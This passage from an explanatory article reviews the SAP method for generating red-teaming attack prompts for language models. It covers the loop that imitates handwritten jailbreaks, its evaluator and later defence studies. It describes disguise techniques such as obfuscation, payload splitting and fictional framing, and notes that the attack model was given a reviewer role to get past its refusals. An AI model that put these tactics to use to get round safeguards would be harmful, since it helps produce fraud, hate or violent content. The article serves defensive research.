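# Semi-Automatic Attack Prompts (SAP): generating red-teaming prompts for language models from human examples

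## What SAP is and the problem it was meant to solve

Semi-Automatic Attack Prompts (SAP) is a method for generating prompts that get language models to produce harmful output. The name also refers to five datasets of these prompts. The method is semi-automatic because people write the first few prompts and a language model writes the rest by imitating them. The model's successful imitations then serve as further examples. Six researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China, the National University of Singapore and Meta AI developed the method. Their paper, *Attack Prompt Generation for Red Teaming and Defending Large Language Models* by Deng, Wang and colleagues, appeared as a preprint in October 2023 and that December in the Findings volume of EMNLP, a large annual conference on natural language processing. Deng and colleagues used the prompts to test other models and to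 train some of them to refuse.

The datasets and code are public in Aatrox103's GitHub repository, *SAP*. Researchers still compare newer techniques with SAP, as in *Be a Multitude to Itself* (2025), but the field has since moved towards attackers that learn through self-play, as in *GPT-Red* (2026). SAP also stands for unrelated machine learning methods, such as safety-aware probing (*Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, 2025), so "SAP" results in a paper may refer to a different method.

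### Red teaming, attack prompts and refusals

A chat model replies to a piece of text called a prompt. Developers train these models to refuse requests for harmful material, and some providers also filter the model's inputs and outputs. An attack prompt is an input written to get harmful output from a model despite these safeguards. Because models often refuse plain requests for harmful material, many attack prompts disguise what they ask for.

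Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output so that its developers can find and fix the weakness. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) defines it as both probing the model, by hand or automatically, and then updating it. A collection of attack prompts can be used to test the model and to train it.

SAP also depends on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave the first large-scale account of it, using GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. If the input contains several English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and ends with another English sentence, the model tends to continue with the French. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change. Brown and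 colleagues typically supplied 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into GPT-3's input. Fine-tuning, the usual alternative, changes the weights and typically needs thousands of examples for each task.

A few good attack prompts are far too few to train a model on, but they may be enough to show a model what to imitate when many more are needed. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that in-context learning relies heavily on the quality of the prompt and the ability of the model. This approach therefore needs good examples and a model capable of imitating them.

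### Prompts written by people

Deng and colleagues start from the trade-off that people write effective attack prompts slowly and at high cost, while models write them cheaply and in bulk, but many are weak. Earlier research supports both claims, though less neatly than this summary suggests.

The first large human collections came from paid crowdworkers. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, asked workers to converse naturally with a chatbot while trying to goad it into an unsafe reply. The resulting Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset (BAD) holds 5,784 conversations. Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, worked on a larger scale, recruiting 324 workers in the United States and collecting 38,961 attacks on models of up to 52 billion parameters. Most of the workers came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where the pay was $7.50 to $9.50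 for a set of five conversations. At that rate, pay alone for the whole collection would have cost between about $58,000 and $74,000. Ganguli and colleagues call fully manual red teaming expensive, and possibly slow, at scale.

The attacks written by paid workers also varied in quality. The workers rated their own attacks as successful only about 35% of the time. Roughly 50 of the 300 or so workers produced about 80% of the attacks, and some of them filled in a template over and over, which pay per task encourages. When several people rated attack success in the same conversations on a five-point scale, their agreement was low (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). Only some human-written prompts are therefore strong enough to be worth imitating.

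Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) supplied such a selection in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*. They borrowed ideas from computer security, reasoning that a model that follows instructions well behaves rather like a computer running programs. Their prompts disguise requests in three ways. Obfuscation alters wording that a filter might catch, code injection or payload splitting breaks a request into parts for the model to reassemble, and virtualization sets the request inside a fictitious scenario. They tried each method on 25 scenarios covering hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product promotion. They counted an attack as successful only if it triggered neither of OpenAI's two filters and did not end in a useless reply such as a refusal. Obfuscation and virtualization succeeded in every scenario, and payload splitting succeeded in 92% of the scenarios in which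 a plain request had failed.

Deng and colleagues use 51 of these handwritten prompts as a comparison set called Dual-Use, a term for technology that can serve good or bad ends. Because of the risk of misuse, Kang and colleagues shared the prompts only with researchers who asked for them. They had informed OpenAI in January 2023, before publication, and OpenAI then changed its models so that many of the specific prompts stopped working, although modified versions still worked. A fixed list of attack prompts can go out of date quickly, so it is useful to have a way to make new ones with little effort.

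However, Kang and colleagues' findings do not fit well with the trade-off's premise that human prompts are slow and expensive to write. They report that each prompt took fewer than ten attempts and no special expertise, and that templates made the attacks easy to multiply. The evidence for that premise comes mainly from the crowdwork, where the aim was a large and varied collection. Writing a few good prompts for a few purposes was evidently not hard in early 2023.

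### Prompts written by models

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model instead of people to write test questions. A second model answered them, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) marked the offensive answers. DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher wrote half a million questions from a one-line instruction, and a chatbot built on the same model answered them. Only 3.7% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but that still came to 18,444 failures.

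Perez and colleagues then tried to raise the rate of offensive replies, but the more forceful methods tended to reduce the variety of questions. The strongest method used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model whenever an answer was offensive. This pushed the rate above 40%, but the model's questions became repetitive, and 78% of them contained the same word. A gentler method was quite similar to what SAP later did. It placed five earlier questions in the model's input as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. This raised the rate and kept about the same variety. Unlike SAP, it took its examples from the machine-written questions, and Perez and colleagues made a point of not relying on human-written ones.

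Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation*, began with human material. They extracted 38,472 single exchanges from BAD and measured how often each human turn provoked an unsafe reply from three dialogue models, Blender, DialoGPT and Plato2. They sampled ten replies per turn from each model and used two automatic classifiers to judge them. They kept the 14,302 turns that drew unsafe replies at least half the time from all three models.

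They then trained a model to do the reverse of what a dialogue model ordinarily does: read a reply and write a remark that could have led to it. They kept the 22,069 of its 42,906 remarks that passed the same test, then generated more for the categories that had few. The resulting dataset, BAD+, holds 122,692 provocative remarks in 12 categories, including insults, threats, drugs and religion. On average, these remarks drew unsafe replies from the three models between 78% and 83% of the time.

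Given these figures, machine-written prompts were not obviously weak. Perez and colleagues also report that one of their reinforcement learning settings produced questions about as difficult and varied as the human ones in BAD. But the attacks targeted an earlier kind of model. Blender, DialoGPT and Plato2 were built for small talk, and the Gopher chatbot's conversational behavior came from a handwritten text placed before the conversation. Success against such systems is weak evidence that the same methods would work against a model extensively trained to refuse.

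The prompts also differed in kind from those in Dual-Use. Perez and colleagues generated questions that might open a chat, and BAD+ consists of single conversational remarks. Deng and colleagues compare one BAD+ prompt with one of their own and criticise the BAD+ prompt for being direct, which makes it easy to recognise as harmful, and too short to spell out what the attacker wants. One comparison proves little about the 122,692 prompts in BAD+, but measurements by Zhang and colleagues also suggest that they are direct. An automatic toxicity rating averaged 0.57 for BAD+ and 0.47 for the human turns it was built from, so the enlarged set was more openly offensive than its source. Zhang and colleagues knew that milder wording is harder to detect, and their method includes a way to reduce toxicity.

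Deng and colleagues wanted prompts as long and well disguised as those by Kang and colleagues, but in numbers closer to what a model can produce. By 2023 they had a tool that Zhang and colleagues had not used: a model that follows instructions well enough to imitate a long, elaborate text from a few examples.

### What the attacker and the defender can do

Perez and colleagues formulate red teaming as a search by an attacker for prompts that lead a target model to produce outputs judged harmful. Given a prompt *x*, the model samples an output *y* from a probability distribution *p*(*y* | *x*), and a judge *r*(*x*, *y*) classifies whether the output is harmful. Deng and colleagues add to this formulation by specifying what each side has to work with.

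Their attacker can send the target model any prompt and read the reply, but has no access to the model's weights or internal computation. An ordinary customer of a commercial model has the same access, and Kang and colleagues also assume it. The SAP attacker starts with some prompts that already work and has to turn them into many more, whereas the attacker in Perez and colleagues' approach starts with only an instruction. Because SAP imitates known attacks, it is better suited to finding out how widely a weakness extends than to discovering a new type of weakness.

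The defender can change the target's weights and aims for a model that refuses attack prompts but remains as capable as before at ordinary tasks. Defending a model this way requires holding its weights or having the owner's permission to train it, whereas attacking it requires only the ability to query it. Deng and colleagues say their defence experiments cover mainly the Alpaca family of open models because some models are closed and resources were limited.

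Publishing the prompts carries a risk that Kang and colleagues had declined to take. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets could facilitate harmful activities and urge caution in handling them. They justify publication by arguing that "stronger attackers can evoke better defense". This argument works to the extent that developers train on the prompts, but people who don't intend to do so can also get them.

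### The eight topics

Every SAP dataset covers the same eight topics, with an equal number of prompts for each:

- fraud
- politics
- pornography and sexual content involving minors
- race
- religion
- suicide
- terrorism
- violence

Deng and colleagues took the topics from earlier research and from OpenAI's content moderation categories. According to OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling*, its free moderation service checks whether a text is sexual, hateful or violent, or promotes self-harm. The accompanying paper, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* by Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), adds harassment, and OpenAI's current documentation lists sexual content involving minors as a separate category. SAP's topics of suicide, violence and sexual content closely match these categories, and its topics of race and religion are two common grounds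 for hateful content.

The other three topics have clearer parallels in research. Politics is one of the 12 categories in BAD+, and terrorism is among the labels that Ganguli and colleagues gave to their crowdworkers' attacks. Fraud corresponds to the scams and phishing that Kang and colleagues studied. They found that OpenAI's filters did not flag scams at all, and suggested that the company might not regard them as malicious use. A test built only on the moderation categories could have missed that gap.

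SAP's eight topics leave out a good deal. None is devoted to drugs, which BAD+ includes, or to the leaking of private information, which Perez and colleagues tested for separately. Ganguli and colleagues used 20 labels and found that reviewers still often chose "Other". They concluded that no fixed list is likely to be complete.

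## How the prompts are generated and selected

SAP needs people only to collect the first attack prompts and write down why each one works. After that, an attack model writes new prompts, a target model answers them, an evaluator scores the answers, and a fixed rule determines which prompts to keep. Deng and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the March 2023 version of a model behind ChatGPT, both to write the prompts and to score the answers.

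### The generation loop

The starting prompts came from two places. Some were by Kang and colleagues, whose code injection and payload splitting methods Deng and colleagues found effective. The rest came from public websites where people shared prompts that had got past ChatGPT's safeguards. Deng and colleagues wrote an explanation for each starting prompt, and the loop then runs as follows:

1. Draw three prompts at random from the set, with their explanations.
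2. Show them to the attack model as examples and ask it for a new prompt of the same kind, with a rationale.
3. Send the new prompt to the target model and collect the output.
4. Ask the evaluator to rate the harm in that output as a whole number from 0 to 10.
5. If the score is above 5, add the new prompt and its rationale to the set. Otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat from step 1 until the set is large enough.

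The attack model refused direct requests for prompts on sensitive topics, so Deng and colleagues gave it the role of a reviewer who tests other models.

The idea of including explanations comes from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Deng and colleagues expected the explanations to help the attack model understand the examples and so write better prompts. The attack model also explains each new prompt, so every example still has an explanation as the set grows. It is plausible that the explanations help, but Deng and colleagues report no run without them, so their effect is unknown. The effect of repeating the process is also unknown. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, credits the iterative process with making the dataset more effective, but Deng and colleagues did not compare prompts from early and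 late rounds.

SAP's evaluator scores only the output *y*, whereas the general formulation of red teaming uses a judge *r*(*x*, *y*) that considers both the prompt *x* and the output. A prompt enters the set when the score *s*(*y*) is above 5, whatever the prompt asked for. A harmful output on the wrong topic therefore counts as a success, and an output that is harmful only as an answer to a particular request may count as a failure.

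### An example

Suppose the loop is collecting prompts about fraud. It draws three examples from the set, and the attack model writes a new prompt that disguises a request for fraudulent material, along with two sentences on why the disguise should work. The target model complies, and the evaluator scores the output 8. Because the score is above 5, the loop adds the prompt and its rationale to the set.

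Some rounds later, the loop draws this prompt as one of its three examples. The attack model imitates it, but this time the target gives a cautious answer with little harmful content. The evaluator scores that answer 5, and the loop discards the imitation because the score must exceed 5. The original prompt stays in the set and can serve as an example again. If its next imitation scores 6, that imitation joins the set and is as likely to be drawn as a prompt that scored 10, because the score only determines whether a prompt is added.

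Prompts are never removed from the set, so the handwritten ones remain but make up a shrinking share of it. Late in a long run, whatever the starting number, the attack model mostly imitates prompts it generated earlier. For example, if a set began with 10 handwritten prompts and grew to 100, about 73% of random draws of three would contain no handwritten prompt. Deng and colleagues do not give the number of starting prompts, so the actual figure could be higher or lower.

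### How reliable the evaluator is

Selection depends entirely on the evaluator's score. The evaluator must give a whole number from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more harm, but its instructions do not define individual scores such as 3 or 7. A cut-off at 5 therefore doesn't correspond to any defined level of harm, and Deng and colleagues had to justify it by testing it.

To test the evaluator, the researchers ran the generation steps without automatic scoring to get 100 attack prompts and their responses, then picked out 50 harmful responses by hand. They also had gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 produce 50 refusals. The evaluator and Perspective API, a free and widely used service that detects toxic comments, each scored both groups. The evaluator separated the groups better, as measured by the area under the ROC curve, which here equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful response scores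 higher than a randomly chosen refusal. With the cut-off at 5, the evaluator's recall was 0.94 and its precision was 1.00.

Recall is the share of the relevant samples that a test finds, and precision is the share of its finds that are correct. Deng and colleagues call the refusals "positive" and the harmful responses "negative", so it is unclear which were the relevant samples here. If they were the harmful responses, the evaluator scored 47 of the 50 above 5 and none of the refusals above 5. The loop would then occasionally discard a good prompt but let in no failed ones. If they were the refusals, the evaluator scored three of the 50 refusals above 5, along with all the harmful responses. Some failed prompts would then get into the set, and the attack model would imitate them.

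Either way, the samples were easy to tell apart. The refusals were short, formulaic texts written by the same model that rated them, and a person had already judged the harmful responses to be clearly harmful. The test left out the other 50 responses from the run, which probably included most of the difficult cases, such as a warning followed by half of what the prompt asked for, a story that mentions a crime but gives no usable detail, or a heated political text that some readers would call legitimate opinion. The choice of cut-off matters most for outputs like these, and the test gives almost no information about them. Other cut-offs might have done about as well as 5 on samples so far apart.

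The test was also small: even with no errors in 50 samples, the true error rate could be as high as about 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. A more informative test would have several people label each output in a random sample and compare their labels with the scores. It might also show how often there is a clear answer, since reviewers in Ganguli and colleagues' study often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded.

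A toxicity detector such as Perspective API would be expected to miss a politely worded plan for a financial scam, because the plan is harmful but not toxic in the way a rude comment is. The comparison with Perspective API supports choosing a general language model over a toxicity detector for this job, but it does not establish that the language model is accurate. Deng and colleagues note that the evaluator misjudges some unusual responses, a problem that reappears when they train models to refuse.

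### Dataset sizes and cost

The number in the name of each SAP dataset is the number of prompts per topic, so the total is eight times as large.

| Dataset | Prompts per topic | Total prompts | Use in Deng and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP5 | 5 | 40 | Starting set for refusal training |
| SAP10 | 10 | 80 | Starting set for refusal training |
| SAP20 | 20 | 160 | Test of models after refusal training |
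| SAP30 | 30 | 240 | Main attack test; starting set for refusal training |
| SAP200 | 200 | 1,600 | Source of examples for the sensitivity test |

Deng and colleagues did not use the largest set, SAP200, in the main attack test or the refusal training. They chose smaller sets for the attack tests because of the cost of evaluation. Anyone who reuses SAP200 is therefore relying on results from the smaller sets.

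SAP200 took about 35 hours to generate and cost about $10 in payments to OpenAI, or roughly 79 seconds and 0.6 cents per prompt. Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers earned $1.50 to $1.90 per attack, which is 240 to 300 times as much. This somewhat overstates SAP's advantage, because a conversation takes more work than a single prompt and the $10 excludes the time people spent collecting and explaining the starting prompts. But that preparation happens only once, so its cost per prompt falls as the set grows, and the method achieves the low cost that Deng and colleagues wanted.

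### Sensitivity to the choice of examples

In-context learning can depend heavily on which examples a model receives and in what order, so a few favorable selections or orderings might have produced most of the good prompts. To test this, Deng and colleagues drew ten sets of three examples from SAP200 and arranged each set in all six possible orders. They generated one prompt from each of the 60 arrangements and recorded its harmfulness score.

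The averages for the ten sets ranged from 7.50 to 8.83, and the averages for the six positions in the table of orders ranged from 7.9 to 8.1. Deng and colleagues conclude that neither the choice nor the order of examples matters much, and the published scores support this somewhat more strongly than they claim. Scores within a single set vary enough that chance alone would give the set averages a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. Their actual standard deviation is also about 0.4, so the gap between the best and worst sets could be entirely noise.

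However, the test has only one score per cell. Running the same arrangement twice might give a different prompt, a different output from the target and a different score. Without repeats, the test can't separate these sources of variation from the effect of order, and it could easily miss a small effect. Every example also came from the finished dataset and had therefore already passed the cut-off, which Deng and colleagues suggest is why the results were stable. The test is therefore more informative about a loop that is already running well than about its first rounds, when the attack model has only the handwritten prompts to imitate.

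All 60 scores were 6 or higher, so all of these prompts would have passed the selection rule. If that is typical, the evaluator rejects few prompts once the set is full of successful ones, and selection matters mainly early on. It would also mean that the attack model can reliably produce more prompts like the ones it is shown, though the results might not differ much from one another. 1,600 prompts that all score 8 are of limited use if most of them are variations on a few ideas.

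### FLIRT and the variety of prompts

Deng and colleagues did not measure variety, but researchers at Amazon had done so for a similar loop two months earlier, in August 2023. *FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduced Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming, which also starts with a few handwritten prompts, has a language model imitate them, and feeds successful imitations back as examples. The targets were mainly versions of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text, and two image classifiers decided whether each image was unsafe.

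The main difference from SAP lies in how the loop stores its examples. SAP's set keeps growing, and each round draws from it at random. FLIRT has a short list of fixed length, so a new prompt can enter only by replacing an old one. Mehrabi and colleagues compared four rules for the replacement:

- **First in, first out:** the new prompt joins the end of the list and the oldest one leaves. The handwritten prompts soon disappear, and later prompts can drift away from the original aim.
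- **Last in, first out:** each new success replaces only the previous one. The other examples, all handwritten, stay where they are.
- **Scoring:** the new prompt replaces the weakest example if its own score is higher.
- **Scoring with last in, first out:** the new prompt replaces the most recent one only if it improves the list, although the loop forces a replacement if nothing has changed for a long time.

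They ran each rule for 1,000 rounds from each of three sets of starting prompts. For comparison, they ran the earlier method of Perez and colleagues, which takes its examples from a pool of machine-written prompts. The results against the standard version of Stable Diffusion were as follows.

| Rule | Prompts that produced an unsafe image | Unique prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 85.2% | 57.1% |
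| Scoring with last in, first out | 69.7% | 97.3% |
| Last in, first out | 63.1% | 94.2% |
| First in, first out | 54.2% | 40.3% |
| Perez and colleagues' method | 33.6% | 97.8% |

Scoring had the highest success rate but often repeated prompts. Mehrabi and colleagues explain that once the model has found a prompt that works very well, it keeps producing the same prompt or close copies. Last in, first out had a much lower success rate but found at least as many different successful prompts, if the unique share is the number of different prompts among each 1,000. On that reading, scoring produced at most 571 different successful prompts. Last in, first out produced about 631 successes with at most 58 repeats, so at least 573 were different.

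Mehrabi and colleagues' remedy was to make variety part of the score. For a list of examples *X*, the score becomes

*Score*(*X*) = *λ*₁ · *O*₁(*X*) + *λ*₂ · *O*₂(*X*),

where *O*₁ adds up how strongly the classifiers judge the resulting images to be unsafe, *O*₂ measures how much the prompts in the list differ from one another in meaning, and the two *λ*s set the weight of each. With *λ*₁ fixed at 1, raising *λ*₂ made the prompts more varied and less successful.

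These results do not apply directly to SAP, which treats every prompt above the cut-off alike and so puts less pressure on the attack model to repeat a single best prompt than FLIRT's scoring rule does. The trade-off was also milder when Mehrabi and colleagues attacked a language model, GPT-Neo, instead of an image generator. The scoring rule succeeded 50.9% of the time with 84.8% unique prompts, and combining it with last in, first out raised those figures to 52.4% and 95.3%. But SAP has no step that checks whether a new prompt resembles an old one, and its harmfulness scores do not measure similarity between prompts. The datasets are public, so anyone can measure the overlap.

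In FLIRT, Mehrabi and colleagues also tested the effect of an imperfect evaluator by flipping a random share of the classifiers' verdicts. The scoring rule's success rate was 89.0% with 5% of the verdicts flipped and 77.6% with 20% flipped, so a loop of this kind can evidently tolerate a fair number of random mistakes. But if an evaluator consistently overrates a certain style of output, the loop will collect prompts that produce that style, and the attack model will imitate them.

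Amazon later used an adapted version of FLIRT on its Nova family of models, according to its technical report (Amazon, 2025). Human evaluators identify the starting prompts, a dedicated language model writes more, and the prompts that draw a prohibited response become the examples for the next round. Amazon extended the loop to conversations of several turns, to multiple languages and to inputs and outputs other than text. It also used the loop to look for false refusals, where a model turns down a harmless request. The automated loop supplemented human testers, who had developed more than 300 attack techniques, and an outside firm that wrote over 9,700 prompts. Amazon also states in its entry in Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* that it generates new prompts from existing adversarial ones to make the Nova models more robust. These documents are evidence that a large developer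 found the technique worth using, but neither gives a success rate for the loop.

### Code and reproducibility

Aatrox103's repository contains the datasets, a script that runs the attack loop, and an example command for generating a set the size of SAP5. It has only three commits and specifies software packages from 2023, including version 0.27.4 of OpenAI's Python library.

Neither the paper nor the repository's README names the target model used to build the released datasets. This omission matters because a prompt enters the set only if it works on that model. If the target was one of the four models that Deng and colleagues later tested, the prompts had already been selected for working on it, so its score in that test would be higher than expected from a fresh set of prompts. The same score on any other model would show that the prompts transfer.

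One model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, both wrote and scored the prompts. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company shut it down on 13 September 2024 and recommended gpt-3.5-turbo as the replacement, then scheduled that model for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Researchers can no longer run the original loop through the standard API, although some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity. They can run it with a newer model, but that model may decline the reviewer's role, and its scores would not be comparable with the published ones.

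The test of the evaluator, which used Perspective API, will soon be just as hard to repeat. The service's last day is 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the service's operators updated it without version numbers, so even before then a new run might not match the old one.

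## What the prompts reveal about the models tested

### The 2023 results

Deng and colleagues tested four models on three sets of prompts: SAP30, the handwritten Dual-Use prompts, and 200 contexts drawn at random from BAD+, which was too large to test in full. Two models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, were from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. The second had also generated the SAP prompts. The other two were open models, Alpaca-LoRA-7B and Alpaca-LoRA-13B, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Alpaca is a version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions but not trained for safety. The average harmfulness scores, out of 10, were as follows.

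| Model | SAP30 | Dual-Use | BAD+ | Lowest SAP30 topic | Highest SAP30 topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 8.70 | 5.41 | 0.63 | 8.30 (religion) | 9.23 (suicide) |
| text-davinci-003 | 7.18 | 6.35 | 1.87 | 6.57 (fraud, politics) | 8.20 (suicide) |
| Alpaca-LoRA-7B | 8.80 | 6.63 | 4.12 | 8.20 (religion) | 9.63 (race) |
| Alpaca-LoRA-13B | 8.72 | 6.33 | 3.44 | 8.10 (fraud) | 9.37 (terrorism) |

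SAP30 had the highest average on all four models. Its lead over Dual-Use ranged from 0.83 points on text-davinci-003 to 3.29 on gpt-3.5-turbo-0301.

The topic scores are harder to interpret. Each is an average over only 30 prompts, so two topics could differ by about half a point by chance if scores vary as much as they did in the sensitivity test. The ranking also changes from model to model. Suicide ranks first on both OpenAI models but sixth of eight on Alpaca-LoRA-7B. Because the evaluator rates the harm in a text, it may also give a text about suicide a higher score than an equally compliant text about fraud.

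The same problem affects the comparison with BAD+. SAP prompts typically ask for a whole piece of writing, such as a plan or a post, whereas a BAD+ context is a conversational remark. In one BAD+ example from Deng and colleagues, Alpaca's harmful reply is a single sentence agreeing to help with a theft. Some BAD+ categories, such as flirtation and medical topics, may not call for a refusal. A low score on BAD+ can therefore mean that the model resisted, or that the remark gave it little chance to write anything very harmful.

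### How much of the lead comes from selection

SAP30 contains only prompts that had already drawn a harmful output from some target model. Dual-Use and BAD+ did not go through that filter, although Zhang and colleagues had screened much of BAD+ against older chatbots. Filtering raises a set's average score without improving any prompt in it. For example, if the Dual-Use prompts that worked on gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 all scored 9 and the rest scored 0, the set's average of 5.41 would mean that about 60% of the prompts worked. Those prompts alone would average 9, which is higher than SAP30's 8.70. Dual-Use may also have been at a disadvantage on this model, because Kang and colleagues had told OpenAI about their prompts two months before the model was released.

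The results for the two OpenAI models also suggest selection. On Dual-Use and BAD+, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 produced less harmful output than text-davinci-003, but on SAP30 it produced more, as one would expect if it had been the target in the generation loop. But there are other possible explanations. The same model wrote the prompts, so they may suit it unusually well. It may also follow long role-playing instructions more faithfully than text-davinci-003 does.

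But selection probably doesn't explain most of the lead. If the loop used a single target, at least three of the four models received prompts chosen for their effect on a different model, and SAP30 still came first on all of them. The sensitivity test is better evidence. Its 60 new prompts imitated examples that had passed the filter, but were scored before any filtering of their own. They averaged 8.0, well above Dual-Use's best average of 6.63. This suggests that imitating successful examples accounts for most of SAP30's advantage and that discarding the failures adds less. The conclusion is tentative because Deng and colleagues don't name the target in that test either. A fairer comparison would filter all three sets on one model and then score them on others.

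### What human feedback protected against

Deng and colleagues attribute the lower scores of the GPT-3.5 models to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the replies that human judges prefer. The BAD+ results fit this explanation, since both GPT-3.5 models scored far below both Alpaca models. The Dual-Use results fit it less well, because text-davinci-003 scored 6.35, almost the same as Alpaca-LoRA-13B at 6.33.

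On SAP30, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 scored within 0.1 points of both Alpaca models. Its training may have protected it against blunt remarks, but it gave almost no protection against these disguised requests. An average of 8.70 means that at least 74% of the outputs scored above 5, because a smaller share could not produce that average even if all of those outputs scored 10.

Only text-davinci-003 showed some resistance, and its score of 7.18 is still high. So in early 2023, a model could refuse openly hostile remarks and still comply with most requests framed as a story or role-play. Later tests show that this changed quickly for some models.

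### SAP200 on eight later models

Other researchers soon used SAP to test defences against jailbreaks, which are attacks that get past a model's safeguards. Zhang, Ding and colleagues ran SAP200 on eight models in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (January 2024, later revised). In their defence, the model first states the intention behind the user's prompt. It is then given that statement and a reminder to follow its safety rules, and answers the prompt. They define the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of replies that contain no phrase from a list of typical refusals.

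| Model | ASR without the defence | ASR with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| MPT-30B-Chat | 89.6% | 19.2% |
| DeepSeek-67B-Chat | 82.4% | 1.56% |
| Vicuna-7B | 73.4% | 0.31% |
| Vicuna-13B | 65.4% | 1.12% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 45.8% | 6.12% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 1.75% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.94% | 0.00% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.56% | 0.00% |

Of the eight undefended models, five complied with roughly half of the prompts or more, and three refused nearly all of them. Size does not explain the difference, since DeepSeek-67B-Chat did worse than the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. Training with human feedback does not explain it either, since Zhang, Ding and colleagues class ChatGLM-6B and DeepSeek-67B-Chat as RLHF models, along with the two Llama models. Which behavior developers reward probably matters more than whether they use human feedback, and Meta trained Llama 2 for safety as well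 as helpfulness.

At least 74% of the SAP30 prompts worked on the March 2023 version of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo by the evaluator's score, but only 28 of the 1,600 SAP200 prompts worked on the November version by the phrase test. The two measures differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. The November version came out only weeks after the SAP preprint, so training on the released prompts is unlikely to explain the change, though similar role-playing prompts had been circulating on public websites for months.

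Zhang, Ding and colleagues also found that most of the models could state an intention for more than 90% of the SAP200 prompts, including models that complied with most of them when undefended. This suggests that the models could describe the danger and still complied, but the evidence is weak because the check mainly tests whether the reply opens with the required phrase. When they replaced all the stated intentions with random text in a test on a different set of jailbreaks, the jailbreaks' success rate stayed below 10%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the two-step format, whether or not the model has understood the prompt.

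### One prompt for a hundred requests

*MoGU* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, May 2024) reports results for SAP prompts under the name SAP30. Without a defence, the attack success rate was 0% on Llama 2, 60% on Vicuna and 65% on Falcon, all with about 7 billion parameters. It was 64% on Baichuan2 and 99% on Dolphin, which had not had a safety review. The paper's defence blends two versions of a model, one trained to comply with everything and one trained to refuse everything, and adjusts the blend to each prompt. With this defence, the rate was 0% on all five models.

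However, Du and colleagues write that the SAP30 test behind these figures "applies the same adversarial prompt to 100 test samples". The example in their appendix takes a request about exploiting software from AdvBench, a separate list of harmful requests, and puts it in a SAP-style story about insurance fraud. The 60% for Vicuna therefore measures how one story performed with many requests and does not reflect the variety of stories in the dataset. Using one story also makes a perfect defence easier to achieve, since a method that recognises it can block all 100 samples.

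*LightDefense* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAP30 had a success rate of 83% on an undefended Vicuna-7B and 0% on Llama 2. Its defence, which makes refusal words more likely at the start of a reply, reduced Vicuna's rate to 2%. Three papers give undefended success rates of 60%, 73.4% and 83% for models called Vicuna-7B. The differences could come from the choice of prompts, the version of Vicuna or the scoring.

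### Why the scores do not share a scale

Deng and colleagues average a harmfulness rating from 0 to 10. Zhang, Ding and colleagues count replies without a refusal phrase. Du and colleagues do the same, and also have GPT-4 rate each reply from 1 to 5. No formula converts one measure into another. An average rating combines how often an attack works with how harmful the result is, while a success rate measures only how often it works. The two rating scales also differ, since a harmless reply scores 0 on Deng's and 1 on Du's.

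Phrase matching also miscounts both refusals and successful attacks. Zhang, Ding and colleagues' list includes the words "illegal" and "unethical", so a detailed fraud plan that mentions that fraud is illegal counts as a refusal. A rambling reply that contains none of the listed phrases counts as a successful attack.

The error can be large. In Du and colleagues' test of undefended Vicuna, phrase matching counted 40 of the 100 replies as safe, but the average rating was 4.72 out of 5. For the average to be that high, at most 14 replies can have scored 3 or lower, so at least 26 replies contained a refusal phrase and still received a rating of 4 or 5. When Du and colleagues added examples of refusals to Vicuna's input, the success rate by phrase matching rose from 60% to 70%, but the average rating fell slightly, to 4.66. For Llama 2 the measures agree, with a success rate of 0% and an average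 rating of 1.00, the lowest possible.

The opposite error was more common in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight kinds of attack on three open models. One attack translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases by phrase matching, but in only 2.7% when a language model judged whether the reply was a specific and convincing answer. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. SAP prompts are in English and may not cause this mistake, but the result shows that a phrase-matching score can mean little unless someone also reads the replies.

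The number of attempts matters too. If an attack has probability *p* of working on each independent attempt, its chance of working at least once in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

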